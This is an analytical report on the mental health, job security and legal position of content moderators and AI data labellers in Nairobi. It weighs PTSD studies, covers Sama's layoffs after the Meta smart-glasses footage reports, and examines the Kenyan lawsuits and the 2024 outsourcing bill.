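Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed former moderators who had worked at Sama between 2019 and 2023 and were suing Meta and Sama. Of the 185 people in the lawsuit, 144 volunteered for an assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81% of those assessed as having severe PTSD, according to Stockwell (2024) in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. That is about 117 people, so reports that more than 140 had severe PTSD overstate the number. The moderators' lawyers filed the results in court on 4 December 2024.

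According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya held the sessions about a year after the moderators had stopped the work, and many of them cried as they described what they had seen. Neither Stockwell nor The Citizen names the questionnaire or interview Kanyanya used to measure severity, so his results are hard to compare with other studies. Kanyanya also diagnosed depression and anxiety disorders. Odongo reports that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills, and that four had developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing images of dead bodies.

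This is strong evidence of suffering. A senior psychiatrist made the diagnoses, the symptoms had lasted at least a year, and some symptoms closely matched what the moderators had seen at work. The 144 moderators made up 78% of the claimants, so they were not just a few of the worst cases in the lawsuit.

But the claimants are not a random sample of moderators. People who were ill had more reason to join a lawsuit seeking 50 million shillings each for mental distress, and perhaps more reason to volunteer for an assessment. If all 144 were among the 260 moderators who lost their jobs at Sama in 2023, and none of the others had severe PTSD, 45% of the 260 would still have had it. The true share could be lower, because some claimants may have left before 2023, along with many healthy colleagues. The assessments don't support the claim by Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, that moderating Facebook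 gives almost everyone lifelong PTSD.

Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause. The symptoms make that plausible, but by the time he saw the moderators they had also lost their jobs and gone to court against one of the world's largest companies. Some came from regions at war. Without assessments from before they started moderating, or a similar group who had done other work at Sama, we can't tell how much of the illness came from moderation and how much from each of these other stresses.

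### How common are these problems?

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. On a standard ten-question scale, 55% were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The share was 78% among Meta's moderators and 47% among TikTok's, but this doesn't show that moderating for Meta was worse, because former moderators were more distressed in general and all the Meta participants had left. More than half of the TikTok participants were still working. The researchers didn't recruit current Meta moderators because the company might be watching them closely.

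The researchers recruited people through online groups for moderators, and some of the 49 former Meta moderators in their study may also be among Kanyanya's 144.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, used the same scale at a single international company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. They found that 24% were in moderate-to-severe distress. Self-selection can't have distorted the result much, because even if all 40 or so who didn't reply were that distressed, the share would be about 40%, still well below 55%. However, fewer than a third of these moderators saw distressing material every day, so their work was probably much milder than moderating Facebook in Nairobi.

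Questionnaires can also overestimate how many people have a disorder. Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers found that only one met the full criteria at the time. They also found current mood disorders in three moderators. Nobody in the comparison group had either condition.

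| Study | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanyanya's assessments | 144 of 185 claimants, Nairobi | Psychiatric assessment | 81% severe PTSD |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators, Africa | Distress questionnaire | 55% moderate-to-severe or worse |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 at one company, mostly in Asia | Distress questionnaire | 24% moderate-to-severe or worse |
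| Gauthier and colleagues | 166 moderators, mostly in Asia | PTSD questionnaire | 26% above cut-off |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 moderators, United States | PTSD questionnaire | 26% above cut-off |
| Same 19 people | | Clinical interview | 5% current PTSD |

The sample had only 19 people, so one more case would have doubled the last figure. The American moderators also had much better jobs. Most earned at least $90,000 a year, and they averaged under five hours a day on distressing material. The Nairobi moderators told Kanyanya they reviewed graphic content for eight hours a day, and sometimes ten. The very high rate in the Nairobi case probably reflects both harsher conditions and how the group was formed.

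### Labellers and Michael Geoffrey Asia

Labelling whales or damaged roofs is unlikely to traumatise anyone. None of the American comparison group had PTSD when interviewed, which supports this, but the researchers had limited the group to people who didn't expect to see distressing material. Labellers who handle violent or sexual content face much the same exposure as moderators.

Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler that he developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties while labelling pornography and sending intimate messages under false identities. Because he did both jobs over the same period, his account can't show how much harm the labelling did by itself.

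Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, describes how paid messaging work harmed him in a way that had little to do with graphic images. He worked from a single room in Mathare, a Nairobi slum, while his wife and children slept beside him. He ran three to five personas, men and women, and earned five cents a message, or $10 for every 200. He couldn't refuse a conversation, however uncomfortable it made him. A confidentiality agreement stopped him from telling his wife what he did, and she believed he was fixing servers.

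Asia served at his church and felt guilty about deceiving lonely people for money. He also began to lose track of who he was. When the platform asked him to prove that he was human, he panicked and insisted that he was a real woman. He grew distant from his wife. The partner of another chat worker he interviewed left and took their two-year-old son. Being able to refuse a conversation or explain the job at home might have helped with this kind of distress, which blurring images would not relieve.

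Scale AI, the American company behind the labelling platform Remotasks, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing subjects and lets them stop a task at any time. It also says it offers an anonymous support line. The right to stop is less useful if workers lose money by using it, which is likely when their pay depends on finished tasks.

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) describes PTSD and drug dependence among workers, based on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines. Interviews like these show that labellers can suffer serious harm, but not how often they do.

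### What the companies offer

Meta says its contracts with outsourcing firms set out what it expects on counselling, training and pay, Stockwell reports. Meta also says moderators can blur graphic images or turn them black and white. Sama didn't respond to Stockwell's or Odongo's questions.

Less information is available about Majorel's Nairobi office. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Oyange, who moderated TikTok videos there, alleges that the work gave him PTSD and that the company dismissed him for demanding better conditions.

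Sama had counsellors on site, but several workers doubted their qualifications and believed they passed information to managers, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. Even if the workers were wrong about managers being told, the belief would be enough to keep people away. For example, someone whose contract ends next month has good reason not to tell a counsellor that she can't cope if she thinks her manager will find out.

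Moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied had similar worries, and those who doubted that counselling was confidential were considerably more distressed. The doubts may have stopped them from getting help, or distress may have made them less trusting. People who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's suffering), but their general distress was not significantly lower. Four in ten moderators thought the service had improved their mental health.

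Odongo reports that Sama's moderators each had about 50,000 shillings of medical cover. If a session with a psychologist costs 4,000 shillings, this cover would pay for 12 sessions and leave about 2,000 shillings for all other medical care.

### Which measures help?

Blurring disturbing images did little to protect viewers' mood in recent experiments. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, asked 309 people, few of them moderators, to judge 32 mostly disturbing images. They randomly assigned people to see the images unaltered, in black and white, or blurred. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Letting another 365 people choose their version didn't help either.

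People who saw the blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't protect them. These experiments were short, so they can't rule out a benefit over months of full shifts. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with working moderators in which black-and-white images improved positive mood but blurring reduced it.

Screening and training have better results, but the evidence comes from TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm that sells moderation. TaskUs gives applicants a psychological test and tells them what the job involves. It also pays moderators for time spent training in how to handle stress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average score for secondary trauma was 21.1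 in the first three months and 21.2 after about 14 months.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because only 131 people completed the last survey, and they had started with lower scores than the rest. Their average rose slightly, from 20.2 to 21.2. The training may have prevented a larger increase, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, and all the researchers worked for TaskUs.

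Reducing exposure to distressing material is probably the most promising measure. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study who saw such material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure per day, but most of their participants spent four hours or less a day on such material, so the finding may not hold for eight-hour shifts.

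Giving moderators one paid hour away from the queue in an eight-hour shift would reduce their exposure but raise the labour cost of each decision by about 14%. An outsourcing firm competing on price will be reluctant to do that unless the client pays for it. Alternating moderation with ordinary labelling would cost less, because the workers would still be producing work the firm could sell.

### When the job ends

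Moderators may need treatment long after they stop working. In *Content Moderation*, Gebrekidan (2024) writes that nobody took responsibility for her trauma after Sama gave her notice. An employer's counselling and medical cover normally end with the job, when the worker also loses the income to pay for treatment. Kiana Monique Arendse, a claimant in the Meta moderators case, says the long legal battle has made it harder for her to find work, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

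Losing a job is worse for moderators who came from other countries, because they need a valid work permit to take another one. The Citizen reports that migrants in the lawsuit say Sama brought them in on special passes instead of work permits. Someone without valid papers can't legally earn the money for treatment and may avoid hospitals for fear of the police. Going home may mean returning to a conflict, or to a place with few psychiatrists, and leaving the only people who understand the job.

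Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, the Nigerian moderator who had asked to go home for Christmas, died in March 2025. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) describes the grief among Nairobi's data workers. Kauna Malgwi, a former moderator diagnosed with PTSD, cited her death in a proposal for better psychological support, though the death doesn't by itself show that the job damaged Olubunmi's health. Malgwi wants moderators to lead some of the group sessions. These groups could keep meeting after a contract ends, and members wouldn't have to worry about a counsellor reporting to their manager. Nobody seems to have tested whether such groups work.

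## Do the jobs last, and do they build a local industry?

Losing a data-work job would matter less if the job led to a better one. Kenya's government and the donors who backed the early firms expected that young people would learn on simple tasks and move on to better jobs, and that Kenya would then sell more valuable digital services abroad. Critics see an industry that depends on a few foreign clients, any of which can leave at any time.

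In 2013 the Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to Digital Jobs Africa, which aimed to reach a million people in six countries, according to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Fairwork notes that President Ruto has since promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, about 28 times the number of people who now work in Kenyan outsourcing. In April 2026, after Meta had ended its contract with Sama, the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, called data work "a very flimsy foundation" for an industry.

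### The smart-glasses footage

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with Kenyan journalists, reported that Sama's labellers in Nairobi were seeing private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. One labeller who met the reporters feared losing everything if his employer found out, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). He had watched people undress and go to the toilet, and didn't think they knew they were recording.

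The labellers were teaching Meta's AI to interpret images. They also read transcripts to check whether the AI had answered users properly, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. Meta said that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI, that this improves the product and that users consent to it. Data regulators in Britain and Kenya took up the matter.

The work stopped quickly. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a Sama night-shift worker identified as Grace says that Meta emptied the labellers' task queues around midnight on the day the story came out, and that managers started looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. Meta told the BBC only that it had paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims.

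On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Most of them worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama said it had tried and failed to save the jobs by negotiating with Meta.

Meta says Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama says it always met them and that nobody had ever told it otherwise. Naftali Wambalo, who has spoken to workers on the glasses project, thinks Meta wanted to stop people talking about it and that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Grace says her managers blamed the Swedish report.

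The news story very probably led to the end of the contract. Meta linked the pause to the workers' claims in its statement to the BBC, and the redundancy notices went out less than seven weeks after the story appeared. But as Tech-ish pointed out, neither company would say in April whether the glasses project was the work that was ending.

It is less clear what Meta objected to. If a supplier's staff describe customers' private videos to journalists, the client may sincerely consider that a breach of standards, while the staff see the standard as a way to silence them. So Meta and Wambalo could be talking about the same thing. Meta's termination notice, or an audit of Sama from before February, would show whether Meta had any other complaint.

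### How big a loss was it?

The 1,108 lost jobs are only about 3% of the 35,000 that the consultancy Genesis estimated for all Kenyan outsourcing, but most of those 35,000 are probably in call centres and other services that had nothing to do with Meta.

It is more useful to compare the job losses with data work alone. Fairwork put Sama's workforce in Kenya at over 3,000 in 2025, which raises the earlier rough total for the known data-work firms from about 6,000 to about 8,000. One client's decision therefore removed around 14% of the jobs at those firms, and up to 37% of the jobs at Sama.

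A profitable outsourcing firm that loses a third of its work can start losing money, because some of its costs stay the same. Suppose a firm earns $3 million a month. It spends 70% of that on wages and other costs that rise and fall with the work, and $750,000 on rent, senior managers and software, which leaves a profit of $150,000. If a client worth 37% of revenue leaves, the firm can cut wages and the other variable costs by 37%, but it still has to pay the $750,000. It then loses about $183,000 a month, even after dismissing everyone who worked for that client.

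Sama said in April that it would keep labelling data and evaluating AI models. Its clients had included GM, Ford, Microsoft and Google, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). Seven months later TIME (2026), citing a letter to creditors, reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. Losing Meta may not have been the only cause, since Sama was also fighting lawsuits, but its other big clients evidently didn't bring enough work to keep it going.

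The liquidation puts the rest of Sama's Nairobi jobs at risk, perhaps 2,000 of them if few people left between April and November. It also ends the company that did most to bring this work to the city. Sama lasted 18 years and had Meta as a client for nine of them, which is evidence against critics who describe the work as fleeting. But workers got very little notice when the relationship with Meta ended.

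### What happened to the people Sama dismissed?

Very little is known about what the 1,108 did next. Sama promised counselling and "transition assistance". Grace told Arends that counselling was all she got, and she didn't trust the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers. Two months after the redundancies she was still working out what to do. She had been at Sama for more than ten years and was earning about 30,000 shillings a month before tax when she lost her job.

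We can't generalise from her account to the other 1,107. People with degrees and a few years' experience may have found work quickly, and they would have had less reason to talk to a journalist. But a mass redundancy is harder on each worker than an individual departure. A labeller who leaves Sama in a normal month might compete with a few dozen others for openings at CloudFactory or Teleperformance, whereas in late April more than a thousand people with similar CVs were looking at once.

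New employers might absorb some of them. Arends reports that ADEC Innovations, a Philippines-based outsourcing company, has pledged $10 million in connection with 2,000 new outsourcing jobs in Kenya. That would more than replace the jobs lost, though not necessarily with data work. The pledge comes to $5,000 a job, which pays for only four to six months at Kenyan seat prices. After that, the jobs will last only if ADEC has clients for them.

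### Remotasks and the small number of buyers

Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to Kenyan workers in 2024. Sama had to follow a legal redundancy procedure, but a platform can block its contractors' accounts. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many Kenyans used Remotasks, so it is unclear whether this loss was bigger than the one at Sama.

Scale AI has had the same trouble with its own clients. In June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in the company, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it was already cutting back and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data, so Meta's investment may only have hastened the break. The quality of the labels may have had little to do with it, and a labeller in Nairobi who does good work can still lose her job because of a deal between two American companies.

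Nearly 500 companies collect or label data for AI, according to SOMO research that Arends cites, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Other businesses buy labels too, but there are many sellers and few very large buyers, so a buyer can usually replace a supplier more easily than a supplier can replace a customer as large as Meta.

Dependence on one client can also make a firm treat that client's displeasure as an emergency. According to Vota, Sama told Daniel Motaung in his 2019 dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama maintains that it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

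Having more clients would reduce a firm's risk of losing much of its work at once. Suppose each client has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year. A firm with one client worth 37% of its work has at least a 10% chance of losing that much within the year. A firm with ten equal clients would have to lose four of them, which has only about a 1.3% chance of happening. This assumes that clients leave for unrelated reasons, as Meta seems to have done. Ten clients would offer much less protection if they all started using the same labelling software.

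Chinese companies began recruiting Kenyan labellers in 2025, which shows that Nairobi can attract new buyers and makes it less dependent on California. However, the reported pay and terms were much worse than Sama's. A worker who moved from Sama to one of these jobs would be worse off, but a count of data workers would not show it.

### Which tasks can software take over?

In 2023, Meta's researchers largely automated the labelling of a large image dataset, which they built with the help of 130 labellers, all in Kenya. The labellers at first took 34 seconds to outline an object. As the software learned from their outlines and began suggesting its own, the time fell to 14 seconds. The software then drew 99.1% of the dataset's 1.1 billion outlines by itself.

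In the earlier invented example, a similar speed-up would raise a labeller's output from 60 labels an hour to about 146 and cut the cost of an accepted label from 7 cents to 2.9. The client could then get the same number of labels from 41 workers instead of 100, and would have to order about 2.4 times as many to keep all 100 employed.

Clients may well order more. One market-research firm, quoted by Arends, expects spending on data labelling to grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034, or about 24% a year. Such forecasts are often little more than a trend line, and even a correct one wouldn't say how many people will have jobs. That depends on four things:

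jobs in Nairobi = spending × share paid for labour × Nairobi's share of that labour ÷ yearly cost of a worker

Even if spending does grow 8.5-fold, the number of jobs in Nairobi could fall by nearly half. This would happen if software took more of the money and the share paid for labour fell from 40% to 10%, clients wanted better-qualified workers who cost four times as much, and Nairobi kept its share of the market. The total paid for labour in Nairobi would still double. Kenya could then have a more valuable industry that employs fewer people, which would suit the government's export plans better than its promise of a million jobs.

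Some clients are already changing whom they hire. Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general labellers in September 2025 and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Meta said in March 2026 that AI would take over more of the content moderation on its apps and that it would rely less on outside contractors. These are announcements by two companies, one of which sells AI and has reason to sound confident about it, but they fit the trend in the labelling figures.

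Judging by how the tasks work, Nairobi's are probably exposed roughly as follows.

| Task | Likely demand for workers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and outlines around common objects | Falling | Software does most of it and people check the rest |
| Transcribing or sorting simple English text | Falling | The rules are clear and models have plenty of examples |
| Removing obvious spam or nudity | Falling | Few decisions need local knowledge |
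| Moderating Somali or Oromo posts | Steadier | Models have less text to learn from, and meanings change with local events |
| Checking AI answers, including in Swahili | May grow | Developers need to test each new model |
| Medical or legal labelling | May grow | Clients pay for judgement, but may want it from people licensed in their own country |

The steadier tasks provide less work. If software handles nine out of ten posts, the remaining moderators will see a higher share of ambiguous and upsetting posts, unless platforms use the software to filter out the worst material first.

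New products create new tasks too. Camera glasses that answer questions hardly existed when Meta first hired Sama in 2017, and by 2026 people in Nairobi were labelling the footage and grading the answers. New tasks like these can keep work in a city for a long time. Whether the same people get the new jobs depends on whether anyone retrains them, and a labeller whose contract ends with the project can't count on her employer to do it.

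### Do workers move on to better jobs?

Samasource told a 2017 meeting in New York that it wanted workers to move on within two years and that their incomes were four times higher after four years. The two-year goal looks roughly met, since entry-level staff stayed 25 months on average in 2020. But this turnover is a success only if workers leave for better jobs, and Grace stayed for more than a decade without earning much more than entry-level pay.

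The claim of a fourfold rise in income needs a comparison group, because many young people earn more at 26 than at 22 wherever they work. The randomised trial of Sama's programme had such a group, and the gain in earnings was far smaller.

Better evidence for the stepping-stone forecast comes from trial participants who had worked at Sama's centre and left before the final survey. They were still earning more than the control group, which the researchers took as a sign that other employers valued their experience. Vota calls this the best evidence that the work was a stepping stone for some people, which seems fair. But the lottery did not decide who left. If the most able workers found other jobs first, they might have earned more than the control group even without working at Sama.

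Those workers also left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a big contract. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how people fare when they all lose the same job in the same month.

Sama's surveys of former staff are much weaker evidence. Vota cites a 2016 audit by ImpactMatters, which found that only 32% of the former workers sampled had completed the follow-up. The claim that 85% of former workers were still working or studying comes from a survey of the same design. If the response rate was the same, about 27% of those sampled reported that they were working or studying and 68% didn't respond, so the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 95%.

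Sama also says it has helped more than 65,000 people improve their livelihoods. That number probably includes workers' families, because fewer than 8,400 people had ever worked for Sama by 2016.

### Has the work built other businesses?

A local industry would need companies that can survive losing any one foreign client. Nobody seems to have counted the firms that former data workers have started. The best-known organisations they have founded, the content moderators' union and the Data Labelers Association, represent workers instead of selling services. These may be better known partly because journalists cover people who sue Meta more than founders of small companies.

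Local clients are hard to find as well. Fairwork's list of Sama's clients includes Meta, Microsoft, NASA, Sony, Verizon and Walmart, but no Kenyan company. Kenya's older outsourcing firms turned to local banks and hospitals when foreign work became scarce after 2009. But labelled data has fewer possible buyers in Kenya, because only organisations that build or test AI systems need it.

Donors paid for some of the growth. Samasource said in 2017 that they had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Subsidised jobs can still be worthwhile, and governments often subsidise young industries, usually in the hope that they will eventually support themselves. Samasource began to make a profit in 2017, but it also won Facebook's work that year, so it is hard to tell whether the subsidies had built a sound business or had kept it running until one very large client arrived.

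Wages are the clearest local benefit. At Sama's salary floor, the 1,108 workers would have earned about 34 million shillings ($264,000) a month together. If each shilling they spent on rent, food and minibuses created another half-shilling of income for someone else, the total would be about 51 million. The half-shilling is a guess, and some workers will have found other paid work. The sum is tiny for Kenya as a whole but would be noticeable in a few neighbourhoods. Low wages bring in little income tax, and total tax revenue is harder to estimate because the outsourcing firms don't say how much profit they report in Kenya.

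CloudFactory is a good test of whether firms can move on to more valuable work. It has been shifting from simple labelling to more complex services, and in 2022 it acquired Hasty, a Berlin company whose tools automate part of image labelling.

CloudFactory's move upmarket benefits Nairobi only if some of the better work is done there. In 2025 only about 4% of the company's workers in Kenya were employees, and the rest were freelancers. If the move is building a local industry, the share of employees should rise, and Kenyans should be running projects and dealing with clients. It won't have built one if the software and the client relationships stay in Europe and America while freelancers in Nairobi check the output.

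Even highly skilled jobs can depend on a decision made abroad. In October 2026 Microsoft said it was planning changes at the engineering centre it had opened in Nairobi in 2019. *Microsoft's Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that about 400 jobs are at risk. Capital FM reports that only part of the centre will close, and Microsoft says it will keep employees in Kenya. A software engineer who loses her job there will probably find another more easily than a labeller would, because many kinds of business need software. Moving to skilled work may therefore do more to keep workers employed than to keep a local office open.

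### What tracking data would decide it?

The 1,108 redundancies are an unusually good chance to find out. With the workers' consent, payroll and tax records could show who was in formal work after six months, two years and five years, and what they earned. Researchers would need to compare these workers with similar labellers at a firm that had kept its clients, because the whole job market may improve or get worse. If most of Sama's former staff do at least as well as that group, and many work outside data labelling, their skills had value without Meta. If they end up in informal work or lower-paid platform jobs, the critics are right about the value of the experience.

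Researchers also need records on firms, because workers could do well individually while the industry disappears. The company registry lists directors, so researchers could match it with former employees' names and count how many started businesses and how many of those businesses survived three years. Outsourcing firms could report, in confidence if necessary, what share of their revenue comes from their largest client, what share comes from Kenya, and how many of their Kenyan staff do something other than labelling or moderation. If the largest client's share fell from 40% to 15% over five years while the number of skilled jobs grew, that would be hard to reconcile with the critics' forecast. If the share stayed at 40% because another client had replaced Meta, the industry would be as dependent as before.

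## Who is legally responsible, and does liability drive work away?

Sama is liquidating its assets while about 185 of its former moderators are still suing it and Meta. If Sama can't pay them, any compensation may depend on whether Meta is also legally responsible. Kenyan courts have ruled repeatedly that they can hear the claims against Meta, but they don't seem to have held a trial on them yet.

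Kenya's government fears that such lawsuits drive employers away, and it has backed a bill that would change who is legally responsible for workers' claims. Some reports say the bill makes outsourcing firms liable and others say it shields their clients, but it could do both.

### Daniel Motaung's case

Motaung, the South African moderator whom Sama fired in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 at Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. His allegations include human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and poor mental health support (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). The trafficking claim is about recruitment, as the former moderators say the companies tricked them into harmful work (Mutura, 2025, *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*).

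Within weeks, Meta asked the court to remove it from the case. Its lawyer, Fred Ojiambo, argued that Meta was a foreign company that did not reside or trade in Kenya, according to The Standard's *Former Facebook moderator wins first round against Meta*. Meta and Sama also asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, and about 80 non-profits publicly supported him.

In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri ruled that Meta was a "proper party" to the case, openDemocracy reported. Motaung's lawyers had argued that Meta offers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. Gakeri also accepted that Motaung had shown a relationship with Meta through Sama. Meta challenged the ruling, and Motaung did not get permission to serve court papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland until January 2024, 20 months after he filed the case.

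### From Sama to Majorel

In January 2023, while Motaung's case was under way, Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Meta, and Majorel prepared to take over. In March, 43 of the moderators losing their jobs sued Meta and both outsourcing firms, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They said Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and Majorel had then blacklisted them, according to Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024). They also accuse Meta of telling Majorel not to hire them.

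Whether these were real redundancies after the change of contractor depends on who employed the moderators. Sama had given up moderation and no longer needed them, but Meta still needed moderators. If Sama was the only employer, the jobs had disappeared, but if Meta was an employer too, it had moved the jobs to another firm without the people who were doing them.

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators. He also ordered Meta and Sama to pay the costs of the moderators' application "jointly or severally", which lets the moderators collect the full amount from either company. According to Mc Laughlin (2023), in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*, Ongaya ordered several government ministries and the Attorney General to review the law on digital work, although they had not taken part in the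 case.

In August the two sides agreed to mediation led by Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. They had 21 days, but the talks continued until October and failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling by asking for extensions. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for contempt, and in December the court refused.

### What the courts have decided so far

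Most of the rulings since then have been about jurisdiction (a court's power to hear a case), not liability (legal responsibility for the harm). A court can have jurisdiction over Meta and still decide after a trial that Meta did nothing wrong.

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Motaung | Meta stays in the case |
| April 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Meta stays in the case |
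| June 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Temporary orders on care and other matters |
| December 2023 | Dismissed moderators | No finding of contempt |
| September 2024 | Both | Court of Appeal lets both cases continue |
| 2025 | Dismissed moderators | No pause for Meta's planned Supreme Court appeal |
| April 2026 | Both, now joined | Witnesses must face cross-examination |

Meta's loss in the Court of Appeal was important, but both appeals challenged rulings made before any trial (Kenya Law, 2024). According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the appeal judges set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions in a separate decision because he had made final orders at a preliminary stage. Nothias notes that an employment judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer" in 2023, partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software. That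 description carries little weight unless a judge reaches the same conclusion after a trial.

In 2025 Meta asked the employment court to pause the case while the company tried to take the jurisdiction question to the Supreme Court. Justice Mathews Nduma refused, saying his court had to proceed.

In April 2026 the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to answer questions about her sworn statement. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, the moderators say the statement misleads the court by claiming that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Sama's witnesses and safety officials must also answer questions. The court also refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended petition.

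There seem to be no reports of a later hearing in the joined case. In August 2026 another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That comes to 120 million shillings each.

Reports disagree about how much the original group wants. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts it at $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. That figure probably comes from a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, in which the petitioners want a fund of that size for victims. Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million, or $1.1 million for each moderator.

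### Is Meta an employer or a customer?

Meta has two main defences. It argues that Kenyan courts have no power over a foreign company with no operations in the country, but judges have so far rejected this. It also argues that it isn't liable for how Sama treated the moderators, because Sama hired them. Only a trial can properly test the second defence. Both companies have also defended their employment practices.

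Meta's second defence is reasonable on its face, because buying a service doesn't normally make someone an employer. A hotel that sends its sheets to a laundry isn't responsible for the laundry workers' wages. But if the hotel supplied the washing machines, timed each worker and decided which workers kept their jobs, it would look much more like their employer.

O'Hanlon's evidence matters because Meta's defence depends partly on how much control it had over individual moderators. Nobody seriously disputes that they used Meta's software and applied Meta's rules. If Meta could also track individual moderators or have them removed, the comparison with an ordinary customer is weak. Its defence is much stronger if it only checked the quality of decisions and left staffing to Sama.

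Even then, the moderators would have to prove each claim separately, and Meta could be liable for one but not another. The diagnoses their lawyers filed in court may support the claim that the work harmed them, but not the claim that Sama dismissed them for organising a union.

### One clause that protects workers and clients

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which the Senate published that November, covers land and counterfeit goods as well as employment. Clauses 10 to 12 deal with outsourcing.

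Clause 10 extends the definition of an employee to people who work remotely or on site in outsourcing. It defines an employer as someone who "has entered into a contract of service" to employ a person. Clause 12 brings remote workplaces under Kenya's safety law.

The disputed rule, clause 11 of Mzalendo's text of *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), requires an outsourcing firm to give its employees the tools they need, even if somebody else owns those tools. The firm must also "be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract, and can't defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

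As TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* interprets this clause, a moderator would know whom to sue for unfair dismissal. If she claimed 2 million shillings from Sama, the company could not defend itself by arguing that she was really working for Meta's benefit.

The clause that makes it easier for her to sue Sama also makes it harder for her to sue Meta. She has no written contract with Meta, and its lawyers could argue that Parliament has chosen to make the outsourcing firm responsible. The rule on tools would also help Meta, because a judge had treated the use of Facebook's software as a sign that Meta was the employer, while the bill treats using someone else's tools as a normal part of outsourcing.

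The bill doesn't contain the word "solely", although the workers who oppose it say it makes outsourcing firms solely liable. The clause doesn't mention immunity for clients either. A court might still find that Meta had an unwritten employment contract with a moderator. It might also hold Meta responsible for trafficking or violating constitutional rights, since those claims don't necessarily depend on who signed the contract.

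Joint liability matters most when an outsourcing firm runs out of money. If workers win 200 million shillings and the firm has only 50 million left for them, it can pay each worker only a quarter of their award. If the client is jointly liable, the workers can collect the other 150 million from the client. Sama is in liquidation, so its former moderators could soon face this problem.

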